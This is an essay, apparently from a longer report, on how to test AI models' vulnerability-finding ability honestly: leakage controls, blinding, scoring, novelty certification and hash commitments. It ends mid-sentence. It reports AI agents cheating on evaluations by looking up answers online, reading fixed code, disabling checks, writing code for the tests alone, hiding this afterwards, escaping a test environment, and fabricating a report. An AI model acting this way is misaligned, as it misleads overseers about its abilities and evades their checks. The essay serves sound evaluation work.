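Even if a flaw is absent from a model's training data, the model can learn about it during the test from the files, tools or instructions that the testers supply. Suppose maintainers disclosed a flaw in an image library last week, and testers restore the code from before the fix. If they do this by copying the project's public repository, the fix may still be on the disk, where the model can read it with one command.

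### Answers within the model's reach

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the containers in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of bug-fixing tasks, open at the correct version of the code but can retain later commits, branches and tags. The researchers clean a container by removing everything that leads to the later history and recreating a single branch that ends at the correct version, then compare an agent's scores on the original and cleaned containers. A clear drop on the cleaned containers suggests that the agent had been using the later history.

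Agents also find answers in stray files and on the web. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of its old test logs for such cases. It used an AI tool to read the transcripts, and people checked every successful case.

One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking up the string or a walkthrough online, one in which o3 did, and none for any other model. Separately, agents had found one of the strings in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible by mistake.

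On CVE-Bench, models have to exploit a known vulnerability, and the scoring program checks the target server for a particular effect. In CAISI's 15-task version, five models sometimes produced the effect without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by flooding it with data. These models got credit for an ability they hadn't shown, even though they hadn't learned any answers. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, closing such loopholes lowered agents' success rates.

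Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, report the share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating. The figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

| Test | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests alone | 0.2% |
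| CVE-Bench | Produced the effect without the vulnerability | 4.8% |

These shares cover all the models, so the effect on any one model could be larger. If GPT-5 had attempted each Cybench puzzle once, three cases would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. The real effect was probably smaller, because CAISI ran some models several times.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked afterwards, and that their written reasoning often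 had not mentioned it.

Testers therefore need to remove the answers and block the model from getting them elsewhere. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI now runs coding tests offline, while its cyber tests allow approved websites and the installation of software packages. A discovery test should be stricter than those cyber tests. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 used a package installer to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to fix, then read the source code. A model looking for a recently fixed flaw could download the fixed version in the same way and compare it with the version being tested. Testers can prevent this by installing everything the model needs before the run and then disconnecting the machine from the internet.

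Clear rules also help, provided that testers enforce them. CAISI used to tell models not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. It now permits the download and forbids looking up exploit code or analyses of the flaw. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a rule. When its researchers can't disable the commands that show a project's history, they search the transcript afterwards and mark a successful run as failed if the agent used those commands. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction alone as a control, because it relies on the model obeying it. They also report that models escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, so testers have to monitor isolation during the run as well as set it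 up beforehand.

### A directory name that spoiled an experiment

Some leaks reveal information about the test rather than the flaw. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes an experiment with a team of AI agents. Three reviewed code with an obvious vulnerability, a coordinator assessed their reports, and another agent was supposed to fix the flaw. All three reviewers reported the flaw as critical, but the team left it in place.

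According to its reasoning, the coordinator overruled the reviewers because the code was in a directory called "vulnfactory", the name of the company's research project on vulnerabilities. The coordinator took the name to mean that the flaw was there on purpose. After the researchers renamed the directory "work", runs fixed the flaw.

Contrast doesn't say how many runs it made with each name, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the coordinator gave the directory's purpose as its reason, which makes coincidence unlikely. The researchers say that without that reasoning, they might have published the failure as a finding about unreliable agents.

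A folder named after a CVE number can also raise a score, because it reveals that the code has a flaw, and perhaps which one. Contrast recommends using neutral names for directories and targets, and checking everything else the agent sees, including error messages and environment variables. For well-known software, neutral names mainly hide the fact that the run is a test, because a model will recognise a program such as curl from its source code whatever the folder is called.

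### Hints from the experimenter

Testers can also give away part of the answer by choosing which code to show the model. In April 2026 Anthropic described several flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, including a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtle, 27-year-old error in how OpenBSD, a related system, handles network connections. Several people then reported finding the same flaws with cheaper models, but most had told their models roughly where to look.

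The first was Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability discovery. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight models the faulty function and some information about its role. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. On OpenBSD, one model recovered the whole explanation and another recovered part of it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also asked the models to consider how two named comparison operations behave when a number wraps around, which is a large part of the answer.

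A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort repeated the test on both versions. Every model found the flaw in every run on the faulty code, but only 6 of 19 runs on the corrected code recognised that it was safe. Three models reported a vulnerability in all three of their runs on the corrected code. Because they gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, their success on the faulty code is very weak evidence of ability.

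In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another company that sells vulnerability-finding tools, told GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 which file to examine. Each model found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three runs. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

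Vidoc's published prompt tells the model to focus on lines 1158 to 1215 of the FreeBSD file, which looks like a strong hint. Vidoc explains that the model under test first divided the file into sections itself, and a separate agent then examined each one. This answers the objection about line numbers well, but a person still chose the file. Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms came from the other 41 of the 42 sections, or whether the agents could reach the web, where information about the flaws was already public.

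Niels Provos described his own attempt in an article for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He had an unusual advantage because he had committed the faulty OpenBSD code himself in 1998. He directed his system at that code, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code. The agent produced no proof of concept, so he used Opus 4.6 with what he calls "some manual steering" to confirm the flaw. The experiment shows that the models could analyse the flaw with an expert's help, but it does not show that they would have found it alone.

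In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which makes code scanners, measured how much it matters which code a model is shown. It gave five models first the whole file and then only the faulty function, with eight runs per model each time. The paper's text and tables disagree about DeepSeek R1, so the figures here cover the other four models. On the whole FreeBSD file, 2 of 32 runs (6%) gave the flaw as their main finding and explained its mechanism. When the models received only the function, 22 of 32 runs (69%) did.

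### The replicators' own case

Fort acknowledges that the first results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search anyway, so a test on one function shows how the model would do within such a system. This is a reasonable defence of testing file by file, since Anthropic's own harness also directs each copy of the model at one file. But that harness chose files without knowing where the flaws were, and most of its searches went to files that did not contain these two flaws.

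In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to meet the objection with a simple scanner that examines each file separately. He first ran six models three times each on the whole faulty FreeBSD file, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. In 17 of 18 runs on the corrected file, they did not report the flaw. The second figure leaves out reports of other supposed flaws in the file, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

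GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Fort's runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. Fort's scanner had the advantage of prompts written for memory errors, a briefing on each file and several rounds of review. Semgrep also counted only each run's main finding. But Fort built the scanner after Anthropic had described the flaw. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the model finds a known flaw puts part of the answer into the prompt, even if unintentionally.

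He then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, a very cheap model, on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed its automatic review. Fort and his coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another, about 26 years old. The API charges for this work, the earlier tests and a scan of OpenBSD came to less than $100 in total.

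These new bugs are much better evidence than the replications because nobody knew the answers in advance. They show that a cheap model can find real flaws in a large program when people review its best candidates. But Fort doesn't say whether Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the 40 candidates that people examined, so we can't tell whether the model would have led anyone to it. The results don't include the OpenBSD flaw.

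Fort later compared official security advisories in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. FreeBSD credited three flaws to AISLE in April 2026 and two to an Anthropic researcher using Claude, or three if an advisory from late March counts. AISLE's system clearly finds flaws that matter to maintainers. But the comparison provides little evidence about the models, because it doesn't account for how much each team spent, how much its human researchers contributed or which parts of FreeBSD it searched.

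Provos makes a similar argument. After he used the OpenBSD flaw to improve his system, it found new flaws and significant bugs in four widely used projects. In one of those projects, the openly available model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, notes on its role and, for OpenBSD, a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully, 1 partly |
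| Vidoc Security | The name of the faulty file, with access to the rest of the code | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Provos, for APNIC | The old OpenBSD code, then an expert's guidance | Not tested | Found |
| Fort, second test | The whole faulty file | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
| Fort, kernel scan | Every file in turn | No result given for this flaw | No result given for this flaw |

To find out whether a cheap model could have made Anthropic's discoveries, testers would have to run it and Anthropic's model on the same code, with the same budget for reviewing reports. They would also have to make sure that nobody involved in the test knew where the flaws were.

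### Who must be blind to what

In the replications, the people who wrote the prompts knew the answers. A blind test separates that knowledge between four parties:

| Party | Needs to know | Must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The code, the rules and the budget | The flaw's location, type or CVE number and, as far as possible, that the run is a test |
| Operator, who runs the model | The target and the fixed prompt | What the flaw is or which file contains it |
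| Judge | The report, the answer key and the scoring rules | Which model wrote the report |
| Target supplier | The flaw | Which models will take part, until the list of targets is final |

The operator should use one prompt for every target and write it before seeing any of them. If the harness examines one file at a time, a program should go through all the files or choose among them by a fixed rule, so that the faulty file gets no special treatment.

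Suppliers need to be blinded because they could otherwise choose flaws that favor or disadvantage a particular model. For example, a supplier who knew that one entrant was poor at finding logic bugs could offer mostly logic bugs.

A small team can do this with two people. One supplies the flaws and judges the reports. The other chooses and runs the models, then removes their names from the reports. A third person should settle disputes, because the person who supplied the flaws may be reluctant to admit a mistake in the answer key. Heelan found such a mistake in his own key only by reading o3's reports.

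Removing names from reports may not hide who wrote them, since models have recognisable writing styles. A fixed report form helps. In the Windows kernel test by Kim and colleagues, every report had to contain a proof of concept, a list of the functions running at the time of the crash, and an explanation that followed a template. The judge never saw the proof of concept's source code, so the explanation had to make sense by itself.

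### Scoring a report

Scoring should start with checks that need no judgement. For a memory error, testers can use CyberGym's method of running the proof of concept on the program before and after the fix. The two copies should differ only by that fix. A later release might contain other fixes, so a report about a different flaw could pass.

| Unfixed version | Fixed version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
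| Crashes | Does not crash | The listed flaw, if the root cause also matches |
| Crashes | Crashes | An incomplete fix or a different flaw |
| Does not crash | Does not crash | The model has not demonstrated a flaw |
| Does not crash | Crashes | The fix introduced a fault, or the two set-ups differ |

*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) gives two explanations for a crash that occurs on both versions. Testers shouldn't count a report of such a crash as finding the listed flaw, or dismiss it as a false alarm, until someone has investigated.

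The testers, not the model, should run these checks. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a separate program reruns every proof of concept after the session, and only those that still work count. *ProtoArena* (2026), a test on flaws in communication protocols, applies fixed checks first. A language model then reviews only the cases that pass and can reject them.

A crash is still not enough, because a program may crash only under conditions that would never occur in real use. Kim and colleagues require the crash to happen under default settings. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that agents find with those that maintainers fix, also requires a check that the faulty code is reachable and behaves as the report describes. If nobody could build a proof of concept, it marks the finding as low confidence rather than rejecting it, which is sensible for logic bugs.

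The judge then compares the root cause in the report with the answer key, which requires a rule, set in advance, for how much has to match. Semgrep's runs on the single FreeBSD function show how much this rule can change the result. Of the 32 runs by the four models other than DeepSeek R1, 31 named the function as faulty and 22 explained the mechanism. None met the strictest standard, which also required stating the limit on the input's length or the size of the overflow. The essay on Mythos says these models mostly failed even when given the function, which is true only by the strictest standard.

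A reasonable rule would require the report to identify the faulty code, the missing or incorrect check, and what goes wrong as a result. Naming the function is too weak a standard if the model was given only that function, and exact byte counts are more than a maintainer needs. Vidoc's wolfSSL test shows why the report should explain what goes wrong. In one run, the model found a missing check in the right function but described the problem as the length of a value, when the real flaw was that the program accepted an unsuitable type of cryptographic hash. Vidoc rightly graded the report as partial. A maintainer who followed it could have added a length check and left the vulnerability in place.

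### What N-Day-Bench's judge missed

N-Day-Bench, the monthly test on newly disclosed flaws, uses a language model as its judge and hides the tested model's name from it. According to mufeedvh, who made the test and presented it on the discussion site Hacker News in April 2026, the tested model starts from "sink hints", which indicate where dangerous data ends up. This makes its task easier than searching the whole program.

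The test's transcripts are public, and readers soon found problems in them. In one case, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the prompt. GPT-5.4 stopped after nine steps, and the judge recorded a miss. Opus used all 24 steps without opening the file, then wrote a vulnerability report that the judge graded "excellent".

The user who noticed this thought Opus had probably invented the report from similar code in its training data. The hint may also have helped Opus guess. Either way, the judge gave top marks to a model that had not examined the code, and no marks to one that had stopped without making anything up.

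Another user found that GLM-5.1 had received a score of 93 for incorrectly reporting that a program failed to reject a certain kind of file link. The report included the lines of code that reject such links. The actual fix dealt with a different kind of link.

N-Day-Bench's scoring rules make such errors more likely. Evidence counts for only 10% of the score, so a report with none could still get 90% if the judge found the rest convincing. The judge also writes the total itself, and no program checks it against the separate marks. The leading models in the April ranking were only a few points apart, so even a modest error rate could have changed their order, though two bad cases aren't enough to estimate that rate.

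Hiding the model's name did nothing to prevent these errors. To catch them, the judge would have had to read the transcript, or at least run a simple check that the model had opened the faulty file. Testers can also measure a judge's reliability by mixing in reports they know are wrong, such as a convincing account of a flaw that the program's code rules out.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts often reveal which model wrote them, so the judge should record a verdict on the report before anyone opens the transcript. A different reader can then find where the model first mentions the flaw and check what it had read by then. If the model describes the flaw before opening the file that contains it, the likely explanations are memory, a hint or a lucky guess. Even a correct report should not count as a discovery in that case until the testers have ruled out these explanations.

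Long runs produce more text than people can read, so CAISI has several AI models review each transcript and combines their verdicts. It found that the models were more reliable when given the intended solution and concrete examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI deliberately made early versions of the tool flag too much, because people can discard a false alarm but will never see a case the tool missed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

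### The record that each score should carry

A benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that no model will find an answer during a run, which is why the form that Angulo and colleagues propose goes with each score, not with the benchmark. It has four fields:

- the groups of test cases that the testers scored separately
- the effort they allowed the model
- the controls against leakage
- whether they repeated the test on newly generated cases

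Only 13% of the documents in their survey reported the effort allowed.

A vulnerability test needs a few more entries. This is how the record might look for an invented test on 40 embargoed flaws:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model version, tools and prompt, all fixed on 1 March |
| Effort allowed | Five attempts per target, two hours each |
| What the model received | The whole program, with no later history and no hints |
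| Groups scored separately | 25 memory errors and 15 logic bugs |
| Leakage through training | No public trace of any flaw before the runs ended; similarity to older flaws unknown |
| Leakage during the run | No internet access; separate monitoring found no breach |
| Newly generated cases | None |
| Blinding | Operator did not know the flaws; judge did not know the models |
| Scoring | Proof of concept run on both versions where possible, then root cause compared |
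| Transcripts | Reviewers read all successful runs and disallowed one |
| Runs repeated | Three, after tool failures |

Testers should keep the evidence behind each entry. *ProtoArena* stores each run's transcript, proof of concept and system logs under one case number, which links them to the verdict. It also repeats runs that failed because of a fault in the tools or the environment, so that the model doesn't lose credit for those faults.

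The testers can publish the record along with the score. They have to withhold transcripts that describe a flaw until maintainers have fixed it, but independent assessors can read them in the meantime.

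## Certifying that a discovery is new

A crash on the right version of a program shows that a reported flaw is real, but not that the flaw is new or that the model found it without help from memory. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues argued that a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew about, can't have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

The argument has four steps:

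1. A zero-day is a flaw that nobody knew to exist.
2. Nobody can describe a flaw without knowing of it, so no training document describes this one.
3. The model therefore can't be repeating a description of it.
4. If the model's report is correct, it must have found the flaw by its own ability.

Testers can't check step 1, because in practice a zero-day is only a flaw that the maintainers don't know about. Anthropic used the term this way when it announced Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Claude Mythos Preview. But one program's developers may easily be unaware of something that another project published years ago.

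Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, because a model that has never seen a description of this flaw may have read about one just like it in related code. Carlini and colleagues credit the models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". Their argument rules out only a remembered description of this particular flaw, which may not exclude much, as one of their best-known cases shows.

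### The FreeBSD flaw and its relative

CVE-2026-4747 is a FreeBSD buffer overflow that several teams later reproduced with cheaper models. The code that checks signed requests to a network file server copies part of each request into a fixed-size buffer without making sure it fits.

Rival Security showed that nearly identical code in MIT Kerberos, a widely used system for verifying users' identities, once had the same flaw. The Kerberos developers fixed it in 2007 as CVE-2007-3999. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), both projects took the code from the University of Michigan.

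| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | University of Michigan code from which both versions descend |
| 2007 | MIT Kerberos fixes the flaw in its version |
| 3 November 2008 | FreeBSD adds its own version, which has the flaw |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic starts using Claude Mythos Preview internally |
| 19 March 2026 | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reports the flaw to FreeBSD |
| 26 March 2026 | FreeBSD publishes the fix and the advisory |

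The flaw was certainly unpublished when the model found it, judging by FreeBSD's records. But if a fix to related code counts as a public trace, the earliest one dates from 2007, and the flaw fails the leak-free condition by more than 18 years.

The article by flyingpenguin concludes that the model's training data contained the 2007 Kerberos fix and that the discovery was "just retrieval". It gives no evidence about the training data, though the fix had been public for so long that the data probably included it. Even then, the model might not have used it, because a missing length check is a common mistake and a capable model could have noticed this one by reading FreeBSD's code. The replications with cheaper models don't show whether the discovery was retrieval, because those models had probably trained on the fix too.

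Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the public record of the finding, includes Carlini's email to FreeBSD. The email traces the flaw to the FreeBSD commit of November 2008 and doesn't mention the earlier flaw in Kerberos. Carlini was "like 99% sure" of the finding but uneasy, because so simple a mistake seemed likely to have been caught already. This is slight evidence that he didn't know about the Kerberos flaw, since he would probably have been less surprised if he had. But the email shows only what Carlini knew, and the model may have retained more.

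Defenders of the finding reply that human researchers also look for old mistakes in new code. Nobody had done so here for 17 years, although anyone could have compared the two projects. That makes the discovery valuable, since FreeBSD's users were exposed to the flaw whatever the model had read, but it doesn't show that memory could not have contributed. Carlini also told flyingpenguin that the case was meant to show how well the model writes exploits, not how well it finds flaws.

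Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, considers it indisputable that language models are finding new bugs, but unclear whether they have radically changed bug discovery or are one more technique that reaches places fuzzers and code scanners cover poorly. Davis expects a larger collection of bugs to provide the answer. That collection would be much more informative if it recorded how new each flaw was.

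### Grades of novelty

"New" can mean at least five things, which differ in how much help the model could have had:

- No public trace: nobody has published anything about this flaw, about the same mistake in related code, or about a closely similar mistake anywhere else.
- A known pattern in unrelated code: nobody has published this flaw, but people have described the same kind of mistake in programs that share no code with this one. Most memory errors probably belong here.
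- Known privately: someone has found the flaw without publishing it. A model can't have learned of it unless its developer had access to the private record.
- Fixed in one branch and not another: the same mistake was public in a related version of the code. CVE-2026-4747 belongs here.
- Reported publicly but not seen as a security flaw: the flaw itself is on record, for instance as an ordinary crash, but nobody recognised the danger.

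Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, gives a possible example of private knowledge. The patch for a flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, seems to have an earlier date in the ledger than Anthropic's report. The maintainers may have found the flaw themselves, or another researcher may have reported it first.

Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that was more dangerous than its public record suggested. In November 2024 the fuzzer Syzkaller reported that part of the Linux kernel was reading outside its permitted memory. The same mistake also let the kernel write there, which is usually more dangerous. The report missed this because the tool that detected the error flags only the first bad access, which was a read. A model that later found the write would have shown that the flaw was more severe than reported, but this wouldn't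 count as discovering the flaw, which was already public.

If a flaw fits several of these descriptions, the certificate should give the one that could have helped the model most. It should also state how similar two mistakes must be to count as the same pattern, because almost any flaw resembles some earlier one if the comparison is loose enough.

The novelty that a finding needs depends on the claim that someone wants to make with it:

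| Claim | What it needs | Does CVE-2026-4747 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers should fix this flaw | The flaw is real and still in the code; novelty doesn't matter | Yes, until the fix |
| The model found something that this project had missed | No earlier report or fix in the project | Yes, on the available evidence |
| The model can't have read the answer | No public trace in this code or related code before training ended, and none in the developer's private data | No |
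| The model can find kinds of mistake that nobody has described | No public trace, including similar patterns in unrelated code | No |
| The model was the first to find the flaw | No earlier finder, public or private | Nobody can certify this |

A buyer choosing a code scanner mainly needs the second claim, and copies of old flaws are good test cases for that purpose. A developer or government that wants to know whether a score reflects memory needs the third claim. Both can use the same findings if the testers report the grades separately.

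### Searching the public record

Someone other than the finder should certify that a discovery is new, because the finder has an interest in the result. The certifier starts by searching the project's tracker, commits and other public records up to the latest date of the model's training data, as testers do for a temporal holdout. Searching for the vulnerable function's name isn't enough, because an old report may describe only a symptom, such as a server that crashes on long requests.

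Next the certifier follows the code back to its source. FreeBSD's fix makes this fairly easy because markj's (2026) commit message in *rpcsec_gss* names the 2008 commit that introduced the flaw. From there the certifier could ask where FreeBSD got the code, which other projects use it, and whether any of them later changed the faulty lines. This would probably have led to MIT Kerberos.

Programmers often rename functions when they copy them, so the certifier should also use a tool that compares code structure and ignores names. The certifier should first search for copies within the same project. Carlini pointed out in his email that FreeBSD had the same mistake in a second place, in a library for ordinary programs.

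A search can miss private repositories, deleted pages and reports in other languages. It can also miss a fix whose message doesn't indicate that it concerned security, or a copy that programmers have since rewritten. The certificate should therefore list the places and dates searched, and state only that the certifier found no trace there.

### Asking the maintainers

Maintainers know about private reports that outsiders cannot search. They can also recognise when a report describes intended behaviour. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the three false alarms that Claude Mythos Preview raised in curl all concerned matters the project's documentation already explained.

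But maintainers may not know the history of related projects. FreeBSD acknowledged Carlini's report the day it arrived, and its advisory (FreeBSD, 2026) credits him "using Claude". Neither the advisory nor the commit message mentions the Kerberos flaw. If a certifier had asked only FreeBSD, it would probably have said that the reported flaw was new.

Maintainers also can't know which vulnerabilities attackers and intelligence agencies have found and kept secret. This matters for a claim that a model was the first to find a vulnerability, but much less for a claim that it didn't recall the vulnerability from its training data, since secret findings are unlikely to be there.

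### Testing the model's memory

The certifier can then ask the model to name the flaw without seeing the code. The model must be the version that made the discovery, because later models may have trained on the advisory. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned of the flaw in training, since it might guess that old networking code contains a missing length check. The certifier should also ask the same question about similar programs that have no known flaw of that kind, to see whether the model gives the same answer.

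Suppose testers ask the model 50 times about each target. If it names a length error in the request-checking code 10 times for the real target and nine times for the others, it is probably guessing. If the counts are 40 and nine, it has very likely read about the flaw.

For copied code, the certifier should also ask the model about known flaws in related code. If the model can describe the 2007 Kerberos flaw from memory, it has certainly trained on some account of it, but the certifier can't tell from the answer whether the model used that knowledge when it examined FreeBSD.

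Changing the code's appearance is a better test of whether the model recognised it. The certifier renames the functions and variables, removes the comments, reorders code where the order doesn't matter, and checks that the program still behaves the same way. The model then searches both versions with the same budget. If it finds the flaw in 12 of 20 runs on the original and 11 of 20 on the disguised version, familiar names contributed little. A fall from 12 to 3 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

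Such a fall could have an innocent cause, because clear names and comments help any reader to understand a program. The certifier can measure this effect by disguising code with planted flaws, which no model can remember:

| Flaw | Found in original code | Found in disguised code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| The flaw under examination | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

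In this invented example, the disguise probably accounts for about 15 of the 45 points, which leaves 30 that recognition might explain. This comparison works best with many planted flaws of similar difficulty. It can't detect every use of memory, because a model that has learned the structure of the Kerberos mistake may recognise it whatever names the code uses, and a disguise can't remove that structure without removing the flaw.

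If anyone can search the training data, the search should also cover related flaws. For CVE-2026-4747, it would include the Kerberos advisory, its CVE number and distinctive lines of the 2007 fix. A match in Anthropic's data would confirm flyingpenguin's assumption that the fix was there, but it would show only that the model could have drawn on it.

A certificate for CVE-2026-4747 might state that the vulnerability is real, that no earlier report to FreeBSD was found, that the same mistake was fixed in MIT Kerberos in 2007, and that the effect of memory is unknown. Readers could rely on that statement, although it is less impressive than "must be genuine".

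### What a published hash proves

A finder who can't yet describe a flaw publicly can still prove they have a report on it by publishing the report's hash, a short code computed with a function such as SHA-3. This published hash is called a commitment. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 hash or to make two different files with the same hash. After the flaw is fixed, the finder publishes the report, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the commitment.

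A match proves that the finder had that exact file, or at least its hash, by the time the code became public. It does not prove that the file describes a real, new flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the committed files "could be empty". A file could also describe a false alarm, or a flaw that someone else had already reported.

A hash also doesn't prove which model found the flaw. FreeBSD's advisory credits only "Claude", and flyingpenguin learned from Carlini's emails that the model was Mythos Preview. According to the same emails, Carlini wrote the search harness and chose FreeBSD as the target, and the model found the flaw while running in that harness. Committing to the full transcript and exact model version would help, though a dishonest finder could invent both. Logs signed by an independent operator who ran the model would be much stronger evidence.

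### Padding

Carlini and colleagues explain that their hashes don't reveal the contents because SHA-3 is hard to reverse. That protects a long report, but not a short and predictable one. Suppose a finder commits to a single line of the form "buffer overflow in function X". If the program has 100,000 functions and there are 50 likely ways to word the flaw, an attacker has only five million lines to try. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a minute and find the match.

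The remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it and to publish the number with the file later. With 256 random bits, guessing is hopeless even if the attacker knows everything else in the file.

Anthropic's description of the ledger lists the fields that go into each hash, and a random number isn't among them. Most entries are probably safe anyway, because they contain long descriptions, a creation time to the second and, in some cases, the hash of a proof of concept. But a random number would be easy to add and would protect even the least detailed entries.

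### Many hashes, few reveals

Commitments can also mislead if the finder reveals only the correct ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and over the next year people disclose flaws in 20 of them. Someone picks 1,000 functions at random and for each one publishes a hash of the claim that it has a flaw. About two of the guesses will be right. If the guesser reveals only those two, these chance results will look like foresight.

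Testers can prevent selective reporting by promising to open every commitment, including the mistakes, on a fixed date. They can also publish one hash for the whole set by hashing each report, combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash remains. Later they can open one report and show that it belongs to the set without revealing the others. If they state the number of reports at the start, they can't quietly add to the set or drop the failures.

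Even an honest count of hashes can exceed the number of flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its totals after it discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another. It marked the duplicates in the ledger, where their hashes remain.

### Whose clock?

A date is only as reliable as the party that records it. Anthropic's record of the FreeBSD finding dates the commitment to 20 March 2026. But the file behind the hash has a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic is very unlikely to have computed this hash in March. The commitment time also matches the file's discovery time to the minute, and that discovery time is a day after Carlini reported the flaw. Both times probably come from Anthropic's internal records, not from the events they describe.

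The same mismatch appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, the record for a flaw in the cryptography library Botan. It gives a commitment date of 28 March for a file with a creation time of 14 May.

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed on its dashboard that a finding's commitment date could be "proved" with its hash. In the later version, Anthropic more accurately warns that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed or first listed the hash. The day when outsiders first saw the hash is therefore more reliable.

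FreeBSD sent its signed advisory to a public mailing list on 26 March, so the date of the FreeBSD discovery doesn't depend on Anthropic's hash. FreeBSD's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), the CVE record, shows that FreeBSD had reserved the number two days earlier. Anthropic's ledger is less helpful. Garrity could not find CVE-2026-4747 in it nearly three weeks after the launch, while Anthropic gives 2 June as the date it revealed the finding. The entry may have lacked its CVE number, as others did, and an archived copy of the ledger would show whether it did.

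A finder who wants a trustworthy date can post the hash to a public mailing list with several independent archives, record it in a public blockchain, or send it to a timestamping service that signs the hash and the time. Using two of these methods protects against the failure of one.

Signatures may not stay reliable. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. The weak algorithms may therefore include older signature methods that timestamping services use. The findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, some of which use SHA-3, so SHA-3 commitments are probably still sound.

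### Anthropic's April hashes

Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes in April 2026 and promised to replace each with a link to the original document within 135 days of Anthropic reporting the flaw to the affected party. For flaws reported by the day of the post, that deadline is 20 August at the latest. The hashes cover fewer than 15 flaws because some reports and their proofs of concept have separate hashes.

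A copy of the post from 17 July still shows all 15 as hashes, with no links. By then Anthropic had published at least one flaw that seems to match one of them, a Botan flaw it revealed on 2 June. The post describes one of its cryptography findings as a certificate check bypass that became public on the morning of the post, which fits the Botan flaw. After 2 June, Anthropic had no obvious reason to keep withholding the April document.

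By November the dashboard also listed a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and a FreeBSD flaw that gives a local user greater privileges. Both resemble descriptions in the April post.

But none of these ledger entries reveals the file behind an April hash. The April hashes use SHA-3-224, while the ledger uses the longer SHA-3-512, and the published Botan file dates from May. Readers can't confirm a match without the original April files. Even the Botan match is uncertain, because the dashboard lists a critical certificate flaw in another library, wolfSSL.

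These flaws were real, and Anthropic very probably knew of them in April. But the April hashes have added little to the evidence, since readers have to rely on advisories and maintainers' records. A tester who publishes hashes as commitments should keep the exact files and later release them so that readers can check them against the original hashes, even if better reports have replaced those files.

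### Proving a flaw without describing it

A commitment shows nothing about a flaw until the finder opens it. A zero-knowledge proof could show immediately that the flaw exists. This is a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a memory error, it could work as follows:

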